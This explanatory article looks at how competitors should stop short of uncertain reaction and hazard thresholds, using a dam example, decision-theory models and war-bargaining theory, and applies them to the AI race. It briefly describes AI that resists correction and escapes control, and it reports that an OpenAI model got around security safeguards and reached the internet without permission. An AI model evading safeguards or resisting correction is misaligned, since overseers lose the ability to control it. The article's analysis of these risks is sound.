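# Stopping short in a capability race when a rival's reaction threshold is uncertain

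## What does it mean to stop short of a threshold one cannot see?

Competitors in an arms race, a military crisis or a race to develop a technology often know that a rival will respond violently if they push too far, but not how far that is. Stopping short means halting or limiting one's own advance before the point where one expects that response, in case the expectation is wrong. The problem belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly to strategic studies, which the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War did much to shape. United Nations commanders faced it in Korea in the autumn of 1950, when their forces pushed north towards the Chinese border and China entered the war. A growing literature now applies similar reasoning to states and companies competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI).

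### A dam on a shared river

Suppose two rival countries, Upland and Lowland, share a river, and Upland is building a dam just above the border. Every metre of height gives Upland more electricity and more control over the water. Lowland's government has said it will not tolerate a dam that endangers its water supply, but it has not said what height would be too high. It has bombers that can reach the site.

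Lowland's *reaction threshold* is the height at which it would actually send the bombers. More generally, a reaction threshold is the point in one side's advance at which a rival responds with force, sabotage or an abrupt end to its own restraint. Lowland's public warning is a *red line*, a declared or implied statement of what act will trigger a reaction. The two can differ because Lowland may be bluffing or may strike earlier than its warning implied, and its ministers may not have agreed on what they would do.

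Upland's analysts put the threshold at 100 metres, though 70 or 130 would not surprise them. If Upland stops at 75 metres, that height is its *precautionary limit*, a stopping point below the best estimate, and the remaining 25 metres are its *safety margin*. Upland loses a definite amount of electricity every year by not building those 25 metres, but the benefit is harder to see. If no bombers come, Upland cannot tell whether the limit kept them away or whether Lowland would never have sent them.

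Strategists have names for most of what could happen next:

- *Deterrence* is the use of a threat to keep a rival from doing something. Lowland warns that a higher wall will mean air raids.
- *Compellence* is the use of pressure to make a rival do something, or undo what it has done. Lowland closes its port to Upland's trade until Upland lets more water through.
- *Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Upland answers the port closure by seizing a ship, and Lowland shells a border post.
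- A *security dilemma* arises when one side's measures for its own safety make the other side feel less safe, so that it arms in turn. Upland puts anti-aircraft guns around the dam, and Lowland, which takes them as a sign that Upland means to keep the water, orders more bombers.
- A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive one aims to forestall an attack that is about to come. Lowland bombs the dam half-built, because bombing a full reservoir would drown its own towns.

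The preventive case is difficult for Upland because Lowland may react well before the dam has done it any harm. The timing depends on Lowland's forecast of the finished dam and on how long the bombers will still be able to destroy the dam.

### Thresholds that nobody decides

The dam has two limits, Lowland's patience and the strength of the rock under it. The rock can bear only so much water, and Upland's engineers are unsure how much. This second limit is a *hazard threshold*, the point at which an activity causes disaster regardless of what any rival decides. If the rock gives way, the flood destroys towns in both countries even though no one in Lowland has given an order.

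A reaction threshold is somebody's decision, so Upland can influence it, whereas no treaty can change the strength of the rock. If Upland guaranteed a minimum flow and let Lowland station inspectors at the gates, Lowland might accept a 120-metre dam. An election in Lowland, however, might lower the threshold to 60 metres overnight. The threshold is also harder to discover than the strength of the rock, because engineers can drill test holes, while Lowland's cabinet has reasons to hide or exaggerate its intentions.

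A stopping point below one threshold may still be above the other. A 90-metre dam may be well within what the rock can bear and still be 10 metres too high for Lowland. The two thresholds may not even be measured on the same scale, since Lowland cares about the flow at the border and the rock fails under the weight of stored water.

### Why some see a race in AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Many of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all such tasks. However, the Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or "SI",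 as its preferred term for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A US–China "dialogue on superintelligence" may therefore be about AI in general.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival. Whether AI could confer one is disputed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a rival's retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting a set of difficult technical conditions.

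The case for racing rests on the possibility of such a lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this case and identify four assumptions behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who develops it, and that someone else is racing or soon will. Many proponents of racing also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one.

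Together, these beliefs make the situation look like a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, two actors who both refrain from racing get 3 points each. If only one races, that actor gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 2 each. Each actor scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

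Officials and executives have expressed similar views. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's proclamation, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more worried about speed, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he still warns that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

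It is much less clear that China sees itself in the same contest. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips. Xi Jinping prefers to speak of a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a commentary in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete without letting rivalry harden into domination or permanent confrontation. But such statements commit a government to little, and one that did mean to race might well make them. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled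 to race if the American story of a race takes hold, which would be an ordinary security dilemma.

### Both kinds of threshold at once

If there is a race, it has a reaction threshold and a hazard threshold, and nobody knows where either lies.

Patell and Guest consider rival governments that fear the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy their countries' independence, and that might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. For them, the policy question is how to keep such governments "below the threshold of escalating to preventive war". The rival's beliefs matter here because fear of a decisive lead could set off an attack even if no such lead is technically possible. The writers they cite differ widely on how likely an attack is, and some would make use of the danger through a regime of mutual sabotage threats called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

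The hazard is that people lose control of the system. AI that is far more capable than its makers might pursue goals they did not intend and resist correction, and Rendall and colleagues argue that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. The likelihood of this is controversial. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also think a preventive strike would be especially likely if a rival could see that the other side's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A single development could then bring a race to both thresholds at once.

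The distinction matters because one side's restraint does not buy the same thing in the two cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a short calculation. A state considers a nuclear first strike that costs *I*. With probability π the strike disarms the rival and wins a prize worth *V*; otherwise the rival retaliates and does damage *D*. Waiting preserves the peace. Striking is exactly as good as waiting when

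π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

The more damage a war would do, the stronger the reason to hold back. For example, if *I* = 1 and π = ½, the prize must exceed 102 for a strike to be worthwhile when retaliation would do 100 units of damage, and 1,002 when it would do 1,000.

In the same model's race to AGI, the answer does not depend on *D*. One side's waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the other side carries on, so a player faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it waits or moves. This result assumes that the rival will carry on regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that what one side does affects whether the other races.

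### What an actor can do instead of going on

Upland can *halt*, leaving the wall at its present height. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI did this temporarily in September 2026, pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Some politicians want a halt required by law. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, who has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

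It can *slow down*, adding two metres a year instead of the planned ten. That gives engineers time to test the rock and diplomats time to sound out Lowland, but the dam will still reach the same thresholds later unless someone uses the time well. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long and costly first stage of building a model. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

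It can *cap one dimension*, holding the wall at 75 metres while it installs better turbines. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed a limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. A cap can fail if it limits the wrong dimension. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI, but this would help little if better methods delivered the feared capability with less computing power. It could instead forbid companies to train and deploy models above a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei leans towards the capability rule, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language account of the same proposals.

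It can *stop on condition that the rival stops*, for example by staying at 75 metres as long as Lowland buys no more bombers. The cautious side then does not fall behind alone, provided that each side can check on the other. Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and their governments would then seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible. He acknowledges that compliance would be difficult to verify, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

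Upland can also *press on*, up to the supposed threshold or past it. This need not be reckless, since Upland may have good evidence that Lowland is bluffing, or may judge that a low dam leaves it at Lowland's mercy. In AI, the usual argument for pressing on is that restraint gives someone else the lead. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the country back against China.

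### Building and putting into use

Upland can finish the wall and leave the gates open. The wall's height stands for capability and closing the gates for deployment. A *capability race* is a contest to build more powerful systems, while a *deployment race* is a contest to put them to use, in weapons, in the economy or in the developer's own laboratory. Lowland might react to the wall or to the closing of the gates. It loses its water only when the gates close, but by then the wall is finished and it may be too late to bomb it.

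Among the companies' own measures, delaying pre-training restrains building, while Anthropic's new waiting period restrains use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Building and use overlap here, because using a model to develop its successor also adds to capability. Amodei's proposals for legislation address both, calling for separate risk assessments before a company trains a model, before it uses the model internally and before it releases the model commercially, according to UA.News.

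States often find it easier to agree on limits to how they use a capability than on limits to what they build. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA noted that no written statement included this. The agreement does not limit what either country can build.

A rival may not find that reassuring. AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind, only played the board game Go, yet Chinese military researchers connected it with the power of the American state, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. They also explain why a rival may put little trust in a promise about use. The government that makes the promise may change its aims or its personnel, and a penalty that would restrain it today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power.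 Limiting the capability itself requires less trust, but it also gives up whatever peaceful benefits the capability would have brought.

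## How close should an actor go to a threshold of unknown location?

The rock under Upland's dam is the easier of the two limits to reason about. If the engineers can estimate how likely it is to fail at each height, they can work out where to stop.

### The stopping rule

Let *b*(*x*) be the benefit of a dam that stands at *x* metres, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the threshold lies below *x*. If it does, the rock gives way, and Upland gets no benefit and suffers a loss *L* from the flood. The expected payoff from building to *x* is

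(1 − *F*(*x*)) *b*(*x*) − *F*(*x*) *L*.

One more metre adds a benefit of *b*′(*x*) if the rock holds, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(*x*). But the threshold may lie within that very metre. The probability of this is *f*(*x*), and it would cost Upland the whole benefit of the dam as well as the flood damage. The payoff is highest where the two effects cancel out:

(1 − *F*(*x*)) *b*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) (*b*(*x*) + *L*), or *f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)) = *b*′(*x*) / (*b*(*x*) + *L*).

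The left side of the second equation is what statisticians call the *hazard rate*, the chance that the next metre brings disaster, given that every metre so far has held. The term also applies to reaction thresholds. The right side is the benefit of the next metre as a fraction of everything Upland would lose in a collapse. Upland should keep building while the hazard rate is below this fraction and stop when it reaches it. There is only one such stopping point if the hazard rate never falls as the dam rises and no metre adds more benefit than the one before.

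Now put in some numbers. Each metre is worth 1 unit, and the engineers think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100 metres. The hazard rate at height *x* is then 1/(100 − *x*), because 100 − *x* metres remain and the threshold is equally likely to be in any of them. Setting this equal to 1/(*x* + *L*) gives

*x* = (100 − *L*) / 2.

If Upland would lose only the dam in a collapse, so that *L* is 0, it should build to 50 metres. If *L* is 20, it should stop at 40. For any larger loss, the formula gives a height below 40, but Upland should still build to 40 because the rock can certainly bear that height.

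The engineers' best estimate of the threshold is the mean, 70 metres, but Upland should not build that high. A 70-metre dam has an even chance of standing, so with *L* at 100 its expected yield is half of 70 minus half of 100, which is −15. Stopping at 40 metres yields a certain 40 units. Building just one metre higher adds 1 unit but carries a 1-in-60 chance of losing about 140, an expected loss of more than 2. Upland therefore needs a safety margin of 30 metres below that estimate, although the engineers have no reason to think that the threshold is closer to 40 than to 100.

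### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose a geological survey narrows the range to between 60 and 80 metres. The best estimate is still 70, but the best stopping point rises from 40 to 60, and so does the payoff.

Upland cannot know in advance how the survey will turn out. It might know only that the survey will place the threshold between 40 and 60, 60 and 80, or 80 and 100 metres, each with equal probability. With *L* at 100, it would then stop at 40, 60 or 80 metres, an average of 60, so the survey is worth up to 20 units before anyone has seen the result. A perfect survey would let Upland build up to the threshold, for an average of 70 units, and would be worth 30, so the rough survey provides two-thirds of the value of complete knowledge.

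More uncertainty does not always call for more caution, as the following table shows. The mean is 70 metres in every row, and the expected payoff is in brackets.

| Range of possible thresholds | Best stop if *L* = 20 | Best stop if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 metres | 60 (60) | 60 (60) |
| 40 to 100 metres | 40 (40) | 40 (40) |
| 0 to 140 metres | 60 (26) | 20 (3) |

In the last row, Upland knows of no safe height. Stopping at the bottom of the range would mean having no dam, so Upland does better to take some risk, and a large one if the flood damage is small. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017), an economic study of shared natural resources that may collapse, cites earlier work with a similar result: uncertainty about a threshold can reduce precaution, depending on what control costs and how much risk it removes.

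### A prize on the far side

The rule compares each metre with the next, so an actor who follows it can miss a large gain further on. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 160 metres, and an old tunnel at 100 metres would feed a second power station. A dam that stands at 100 metres is now worth 200 units instead of 100.

When *L* is 100, the forty-first metre is still not worth building on its own. But a dam of 100 metres has an even chance of standing, so its expected value is half of 200 minus half of 100, or 50 units, which is more than the 40 units from stopping early. Upland should keep building until it reaches the tunnel, then stop.

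This result is fragile. If *L* is 120, both plans yield 40, and if *L* is higher, stopping is better again. If *L* is 100 but the tunnel makes the dam worth only 180, the advantage over stopping also disappears. Overestimating the dam's value by a tenth would therefore be enough to mislead Upland, which would be accepting an even chance of disaster based on that estimate.

### What an uneventful step reveals

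Upland builds to 50 metres and the rock holds. If the original range was 40 to 100 metres, the threshold must now lie between 50 and 100, and the best estimate has risen from 70 to 75. But the next metre is more dangerous than before, because the threshold must lie somewhere in a range that is now shorter. The hazard rate has risen from 1/60 to 1/50 per metre. With *L* at 100, Upland should stay at 50 metres.

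Upland has learned only that the threshold lies further on, not how much closer it has come. Diekert calls this "affirmative" learning and shows that it removes the usual argument for small steps. Upland has a 5/6 chance of getting safely from 40 to 50 metres in one step. Adding one metre at a time gives the same chance, since 59/60 × 58/59 × … × 50/51 = 5/6.

In Diekert's basic model, the best policy is therefore to experiment once or never. A user who prefers to stay put today will have the same information tomorrow, and so will stay put again. A user who wants to go further faces the same total risk whether they take one step or several, so they do better to take one step and get the benefits sooner.

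The size of the single step depends on how much the user already has. In Diekert's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the whole resource, and satisfaction grows with the square root of consumption. If *s* is the share of the resource that the user knows to be safe, and *β* is the weight of the next period relative to the present one, the best step is

(1 − (1 + 2*β*)*s*) / 3*β*.

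A user with a larger safe share has more to lose, so it should risk less to find out whether it can take more. With *β* at 0.8, a user with no safe share should go to about 42 per cent of the resource. One that already has 20 per cent should go to 40 per cent, and one with more than about 38 per cent should not move.

Where an actor should stop can thus depend on where it started. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, had found something similar for an aquifer that salt water will ruin if the water table falls below some level. If the managers know that level, the best plan leads to the same water table from any starting point. If they don't, there is a range of water tables at which they should pump out exactly as much as flows in. Pumping more would be worthwhile under certainty, but the risk of ruin outweighs the gain. There is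 also no reason to pump less, because the present level has already proved safe.

For Upland, with *L* at 100, every height from 40 to 100 metres is in such a range. Two countries with the same beliefs and the same stakes may therefore be right to stop at different heights, one at 45 metres and the other at 65, because the second had built further before it began to worry. Building to 65 metres may still have been a bad gamble.

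Small steps do make sense if going far past the threshold is worse than going slightly past it. Diekert gives this as one of two reasons for the gradual approach in Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014). The other is that an economy cannot replace its capital overnight, so it has to move in stages anyway. Lemoine and Traeger simulated climate policy with a policymaker who learns where a tipping point lies from the climate's response in each period. The possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

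Matters get worse if several users share one threshold, because each keeps the gains from its own step while everyone bears the risk. A successful step also shows the others that more is safe, and since no one is rewarded for providing that information, users have some reason to take smaller steps. But Diekert finds that in most cases they go too far. In the worked example, a single owner stops once 38 per cent of the resource has proved safe, whereas ten independent users go on until about 64 per cent has. If less than 20 per cent is known to be safe at the outset, the ten users grab the whole resource at once and destroy it. They may do so even when a cautious outcome is available, because nobody gains by holding back alone if all the others are grabbing. Participants in a laboratory experiment that Diekert cites failed to settle on the cautious outcome.

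### Reactions that come late

So far we have assumed that crossing the threshold has an immediate effect. But the effect may be delayed, just as a dam can stand for years on rock that is already failing. An uneventful step is then much weaker evidence that the threshold has not been crossed.

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare approaching an unknown threshold to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the accident, but the ice holds for a while, and the skater can still turn back towards the shore. In their model, the planner doesn't observe the trigger and learns of it only when the catastrophe occurs. At any moment, there is some probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, which they call the *legacy of the past*.

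The legacy, which is the chance that the rock is already doomed, can fall surprisingly slowly. Suppose that Upland raises the dam from 40 to 70 metres in one go, and that overloaded rock takes ten years on average to fail, with the same chance of failing in every year that it survives. The legacy is 50 per cent when the work ends, 27 per cent after ten quiet years and 5 per cent after thirty. If Upland instead spreads the work over three years, at 10 metres a year, and sees no trouble, the legacy at the end is still about 46 per cent, so three quiet years of building are very little evidence that the rock will hold.

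Delay affects how far an actor should go in two ways. First, a planner who discounts the future gives later harm less weight and so takes more risk. The second effect depends on the legacy and on whether a retreat would still help.

If a retreat would do little to limit the damage, then the planner in Liski and Salanié's model advances until

marginal gain = *k* [(1 − *q*)*hD* + *qD*′].

*q* is the legacy, *h* the hazard rate, *D* the damage from a catastrophe, and *D*′ the extra damage from one more unit of advance. *k* is the discount for delay, which is two-thirds when the average delay is ten years and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. The first term in the brackets is the risk of setting off a catastrophe, and the second is the harm from worsening one that is already on its way. When there is no delay, *q* is 0 and *k* is 1, and the condition becomes the rule for the dam, with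 *D* in place of *b* + *L*.

A larger legacy then makes the planner bolder. If the disaster is probably coming and will be about as bad in any case, the planner has less reason to forgo benefits in the meantime. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their example, an epidemic causes the health system to break down at an unknown level of infections, and the planner gives great weight to production. This planner would stop at an infection level of 50 if sure that nothing had yet gone wrong, and at 110 if sure that a breakdown was coming.

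The opposite happens if a retreat would greatly reduce the damage. A planner who gives more weight to saving lives starts with a complete lockdown, so that fewer people are infected if the system breaks down. As time passes without a breakdown, the legacy shrinks and the planner relaxes the lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is larger. Infections eventually return to their starting level.

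Upland is probably in this second position, because a lower reservoir would cause a smaller flood. After building quickly, it should let out some of the water, wait, and refill the reservoir if the rock holds. This policy follows from consistent beliefs and aims, though it may look indecisive. Tankov (2025) reaches a related result for emissions with an uncertain carbon budget, where noisy measurements make it hard to tell whether the climate has passed a tipping point. The best policy there alternates between strong and weak restraint as the perceived risk changes.

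Diekert also considers late reactions and finds that it is still best to experiment at most once. The two results are compatible because, in Diekert's basic model, the collapse is equally bad however far the users have gone when it happens, so they would gain nothing by pulling back.

### When nobody can give the probabilities

Every calculation so far has needed a probability for each possible threshold, but there may be no sound way to estimate these probabilities for a disaster without precedent. The *precautionary principle* is a response to this difficulty. In its best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

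This leaves open how much precaution to take. On one strict reading, an actor chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Upland would then need to know only the lowest height at which the rock might fail. If that height is 40 metres, Upland stops at 40. The stopping rule gives the same answer for any loss above 20.

But the strict reading gives the same answer even when the loss is trivial. In the tunnel example, if *L* were only 1, continuing to 100 metres would yield an expected 99.5 units, yet Upland would still have to settle for 40. The most pessimistic engineer would also determine where Upland stopped. If one engineer could not rule out a failure at 5 metres, Upland would have to stop at 5.

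A more moderate approach is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what Upland gets and what it could have got if it had known the threshold. If Upland stops at 40 metres, its greatest regret is 60, because the rock might have borne 100. If it builds to a greater height *x*, the rock may fail just short of *x*. Upland then loses *L* when it could have gained almost *x*, so its regret is close to *x* + *L*. If *L* is above 20, that is more than 60, so Upland should stop at 40.

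This is the same stopping point that the stopping rule gave, but finding it required no probabilities. So the case for stopping early in the basic example does not rest on the assumption that all threshold heights are equally likely. It still depends on the range of possible thresholds and the size of the loss, neither of which the precautionary principle can supply.

A more serious objection is that stopping has risks too. Suppose that a dam of less than 60 metres cannot hold back the spring floods, which would do damage worth *C* on average. Stopping at 40 then yields 40 − *C*. With *L* at 100, building to 60 yields about 7, because the rock has a one-in-three chance of failing. If *C* is more than about 33, Upland should build on, even though the rock is no stronger than before. Officials who applied the principle only to the risk of building would overlook the floods. If they applied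 it to both risks, they would have to rule out both stopping and building on. The stopping rule avoids this problem as long as the expected damage from stopping at each height is subtracted from the benefit of that height.

The precautionary principle may be more useful as a way to bind later decision-makers. In *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, Martimort and Guillouet define it as an institutional cap, fixed for a set period, on an activity, and examine when such a cap is worthwhile. They note that critics often accuse the principle of stifling innovation and growth. Liski and Salanié describe a related model by Martimort and Guillouet in which a planner's later selves may not know what the earlier ones did.

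That kind of ignorance is dangerous when reactions come late. A new government in Upland that sees a dam standing without trouble at 70 metres may take this as proof that the rock is sound, without knowing that the last 30 metres are only three years old. A cap would keep it from building higher until enough time had passed for the lack of trouble to count as evidence. But a cap also blocks an advance that has become safe. If Upland fixed the height at 40 metres for ten years, and a survey a month later placed the threshold between 80 and 100, it would have to forgo 40 units of benefit until the cap expired. Upland could avoid much of that loss with a cap that can be raised in response to new surveys, but not merely because nothing has gone wrong.

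## What changes when the threshold belongs to a rival?

Unlike the rock, Lowland's cabinet has reasons to misstate its threshold, and it may not know where the threshold is. It can also move the threshold, and it draws conclusions about Upland from how many metres Upland builds.

### Why a rival misstates its threshold

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments that know this still fail to agree on one. He illustrates the puzzle with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

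One of Fearon's answers is *private information*, meaning something one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. Suppose Upland and Lowland are dividing river benefits worth 100 units, again with even odds in a war. War would cost Upland 20, leaving it 30 on average. It would cost Lowland *c*, which as far as Upland knows is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 40. Lowland can expect 50 − *c* from war, so it accepts any offer of at least that much.

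An offer of 50 is safe. If Upland offers a smaller amount *y*, Lowland accepts with a probability of (*y* − 10)/40, and Upland's expected payoff is

(*y* − 10)/40 × (100 − *y*) + (50 − *y*)/40 × 30.

Upland's expected payoff is highest when *y* is 40. It then has a 75 per cent chance of keeping 60 and a 25 per cent chance of a war that leaves it 30, for an average of 52.5. The safe offer would have given it 50, so it is running a 25 per cent risk of war for an expected gain of 2.5.

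The risk is worth running only because war would leave Upland with more than 10. If war leaves it *W*, its best offer is (110 − *W*)/2, which rises to the safe offer of 50 when *W* falls to 10. If *W* is lower still, Upland still offers 50.

The stopping rule for the dam applies here in another form. The share that Upland can demand without a war is between 50 and 90, with a best estimate of 70. Upland stops at 60, where the hazard rate is 1/30 and one more unit is worth 1/30 of what Upland would lose in a war.

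Upland does worse if it is too sure of its estimate. Suppose its analysts wrongly place the threshold between 65 and 75. The best estimate is still 70, but Upland now demands 65 and believes this carries no risk, when the true risk of war is 37.5 per cent. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often overstate the precision of what they know about an opponent. He expects such errors to be most common when the people who run a state's diplomacy have no part in the estimate, or when its leaders have no combat experience.

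Upland can't learn Lowland's cost of war, *c*, by asking if Lowland can lie without penalty. To get the best offer, Lowland will claim that *c* is zero, whether or not that is true. Lowland also benefits from keeping *c* secret. If Upland knew *c*, it would offer exactly 50 − *c*, which is 30 on average. Without that knowledge, Lowland gets 41.25 on average, even after allowing for the wars. Upland could learn more only from a costly signal, one that an insincere Lowland would not find worth imitating.

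Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Germany's leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but a bluffing Russia would have sent the same warning, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, hid the extent of his support for Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

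A rival may also have reason to look weaker than it is. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct this mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

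Even with a good estimate, the outcome depends heavily on luck. In the example, Upland makes the same offer whether or not Lowland turns out to be willing to fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues on similar grounds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If Upland demands 60 and avoids war, that is poor evidence that the demand was prudent.

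### A threshold its owner may not know

In Fearon's example, Lowland at least knows its own costs. A cabinet that has not yet agreed on what it would do can only forecast its own decision, which domestic politics may determine.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how much this can matter. In his model, a governing party decides whether to accept an offer or fight, and it cares about its own share of the country's resources. Suppose the party takes 90 per cent of Lowland's resources while in office and 10 per cent while out of office. War destroys a fifth of the river's value, and each country has an even chance of winning. War is worth 40 to Lowland as a whole, so Lowland should accept an offer of 40.

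But suppose the party has only an even chance of staying in power in peacetime, and would be certain to stay in power after a victory. It can expect 36 from war. From a peaceful share of *x* it can expect only half of *x*, so it will fight rather than accept less than 72. Upland would rather fight than give up more than 60, so no offer is acceptable to both. If the party were safe in office, it would accept 40. Upland could study Lowland's army perfectly and still miss this higher threshold, and Lowland's own generals might miss it too.

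Thresholds also move when weapons change. In Fearon's $100 example, peace is possible at any split that gives each player between $30 and $70. If a new weapon gives whichever side attacks first a 60 per cent chance of winning, attacking is worth $40 to either player, and the range shrinks to between $40 and $60. If the attacker's chance is 75 per cent, attacking is worth $55 to either, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that such an extreme case explains many wars. He thinks a first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range, which makes other problems harder to solve. Still, even the 60 per cent weapon would make Upland's demand for 65, which was previously safe, provoke an attack.

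### Why growing power can itself bring an attack

So far Lowland has attacked only when Upland misjudged it. But Lowland may also attack when both sides know everything about each other, because of a *commitment problem*. There is a bargain that both sides prefer to war, but one side will later have reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Let the river now be worth 100 units every year. The winner of a war would control it for good, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The odds are even today, so Lowland can expect 40 a year if it attacks now. Once the dam is finished, Upland could use it to flood the roads that Lowland's army needs, which would raise Upland's chance of winning to 85 per cent. Upland could then expect 68 a year from war and would not settle for less, leaving Lowland with at most 32.

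Upland can try to persuade Lowland not to attack by letting it have the whole river this year. Lowland would get 60 more than it would from war this year, but 8 less in every later year. If Lowland discounts the future by less than about 13 per cent a year, it would rather attack now. Upland could promise to take less than 68 after the dam is finished, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

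Powell gives the general condition. Let *p* be the rising side's present chance of winning, Δ the increase in that chance, *d* the share of the prize that war destroys, and *β* the weight of next year relative to this one. The declining side prefers to attack now if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > (1 − *β*) + *β*[1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)].

The left side is what it can expect each year from attacking now. The right side is the most it can expect from waiting, averaged over time. If it cares about the future almost as much as the present, the condition is close to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, meaning that its gain from fighting now instead of later exceeds what the war would destroy. When *d* is a fifth, an increase Δ of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition.

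Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that the rising state may therefore gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. In this model, Lowland can have that fear even if it does not expect a stronger Upland to attack. If Upland builds a smaller dam that raises its chance of winning to 75 per cent instead of 85, it can take 60 a year and still leave Lowland 40, as much as Lowland could get by attacking. War now would give Upland only 40. The smaller dam works only if Upland cannot easily enlarge it later, because if Lowland expects Upland to add the remaining metres, it will still base its decision on 85 per cent.

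Taking small steps instead of one large one can make Upland safer against Lowland, although it doesn't help with the rock when collapse is immediate. Suppose that Upland's chance of winning rises from 50 to 85 per cent over five years, and that Lowland keeps the whole river until then, as it could in Powell's version of the game, where the declining side makes the offers. A Lowland that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would attack if the change took one year, but not if it took five, because it would have the whole river for those five years. This works only if Upland waits to make its demands. If Upland raises them each year as its position improves, the same Lowland attacks at the start.

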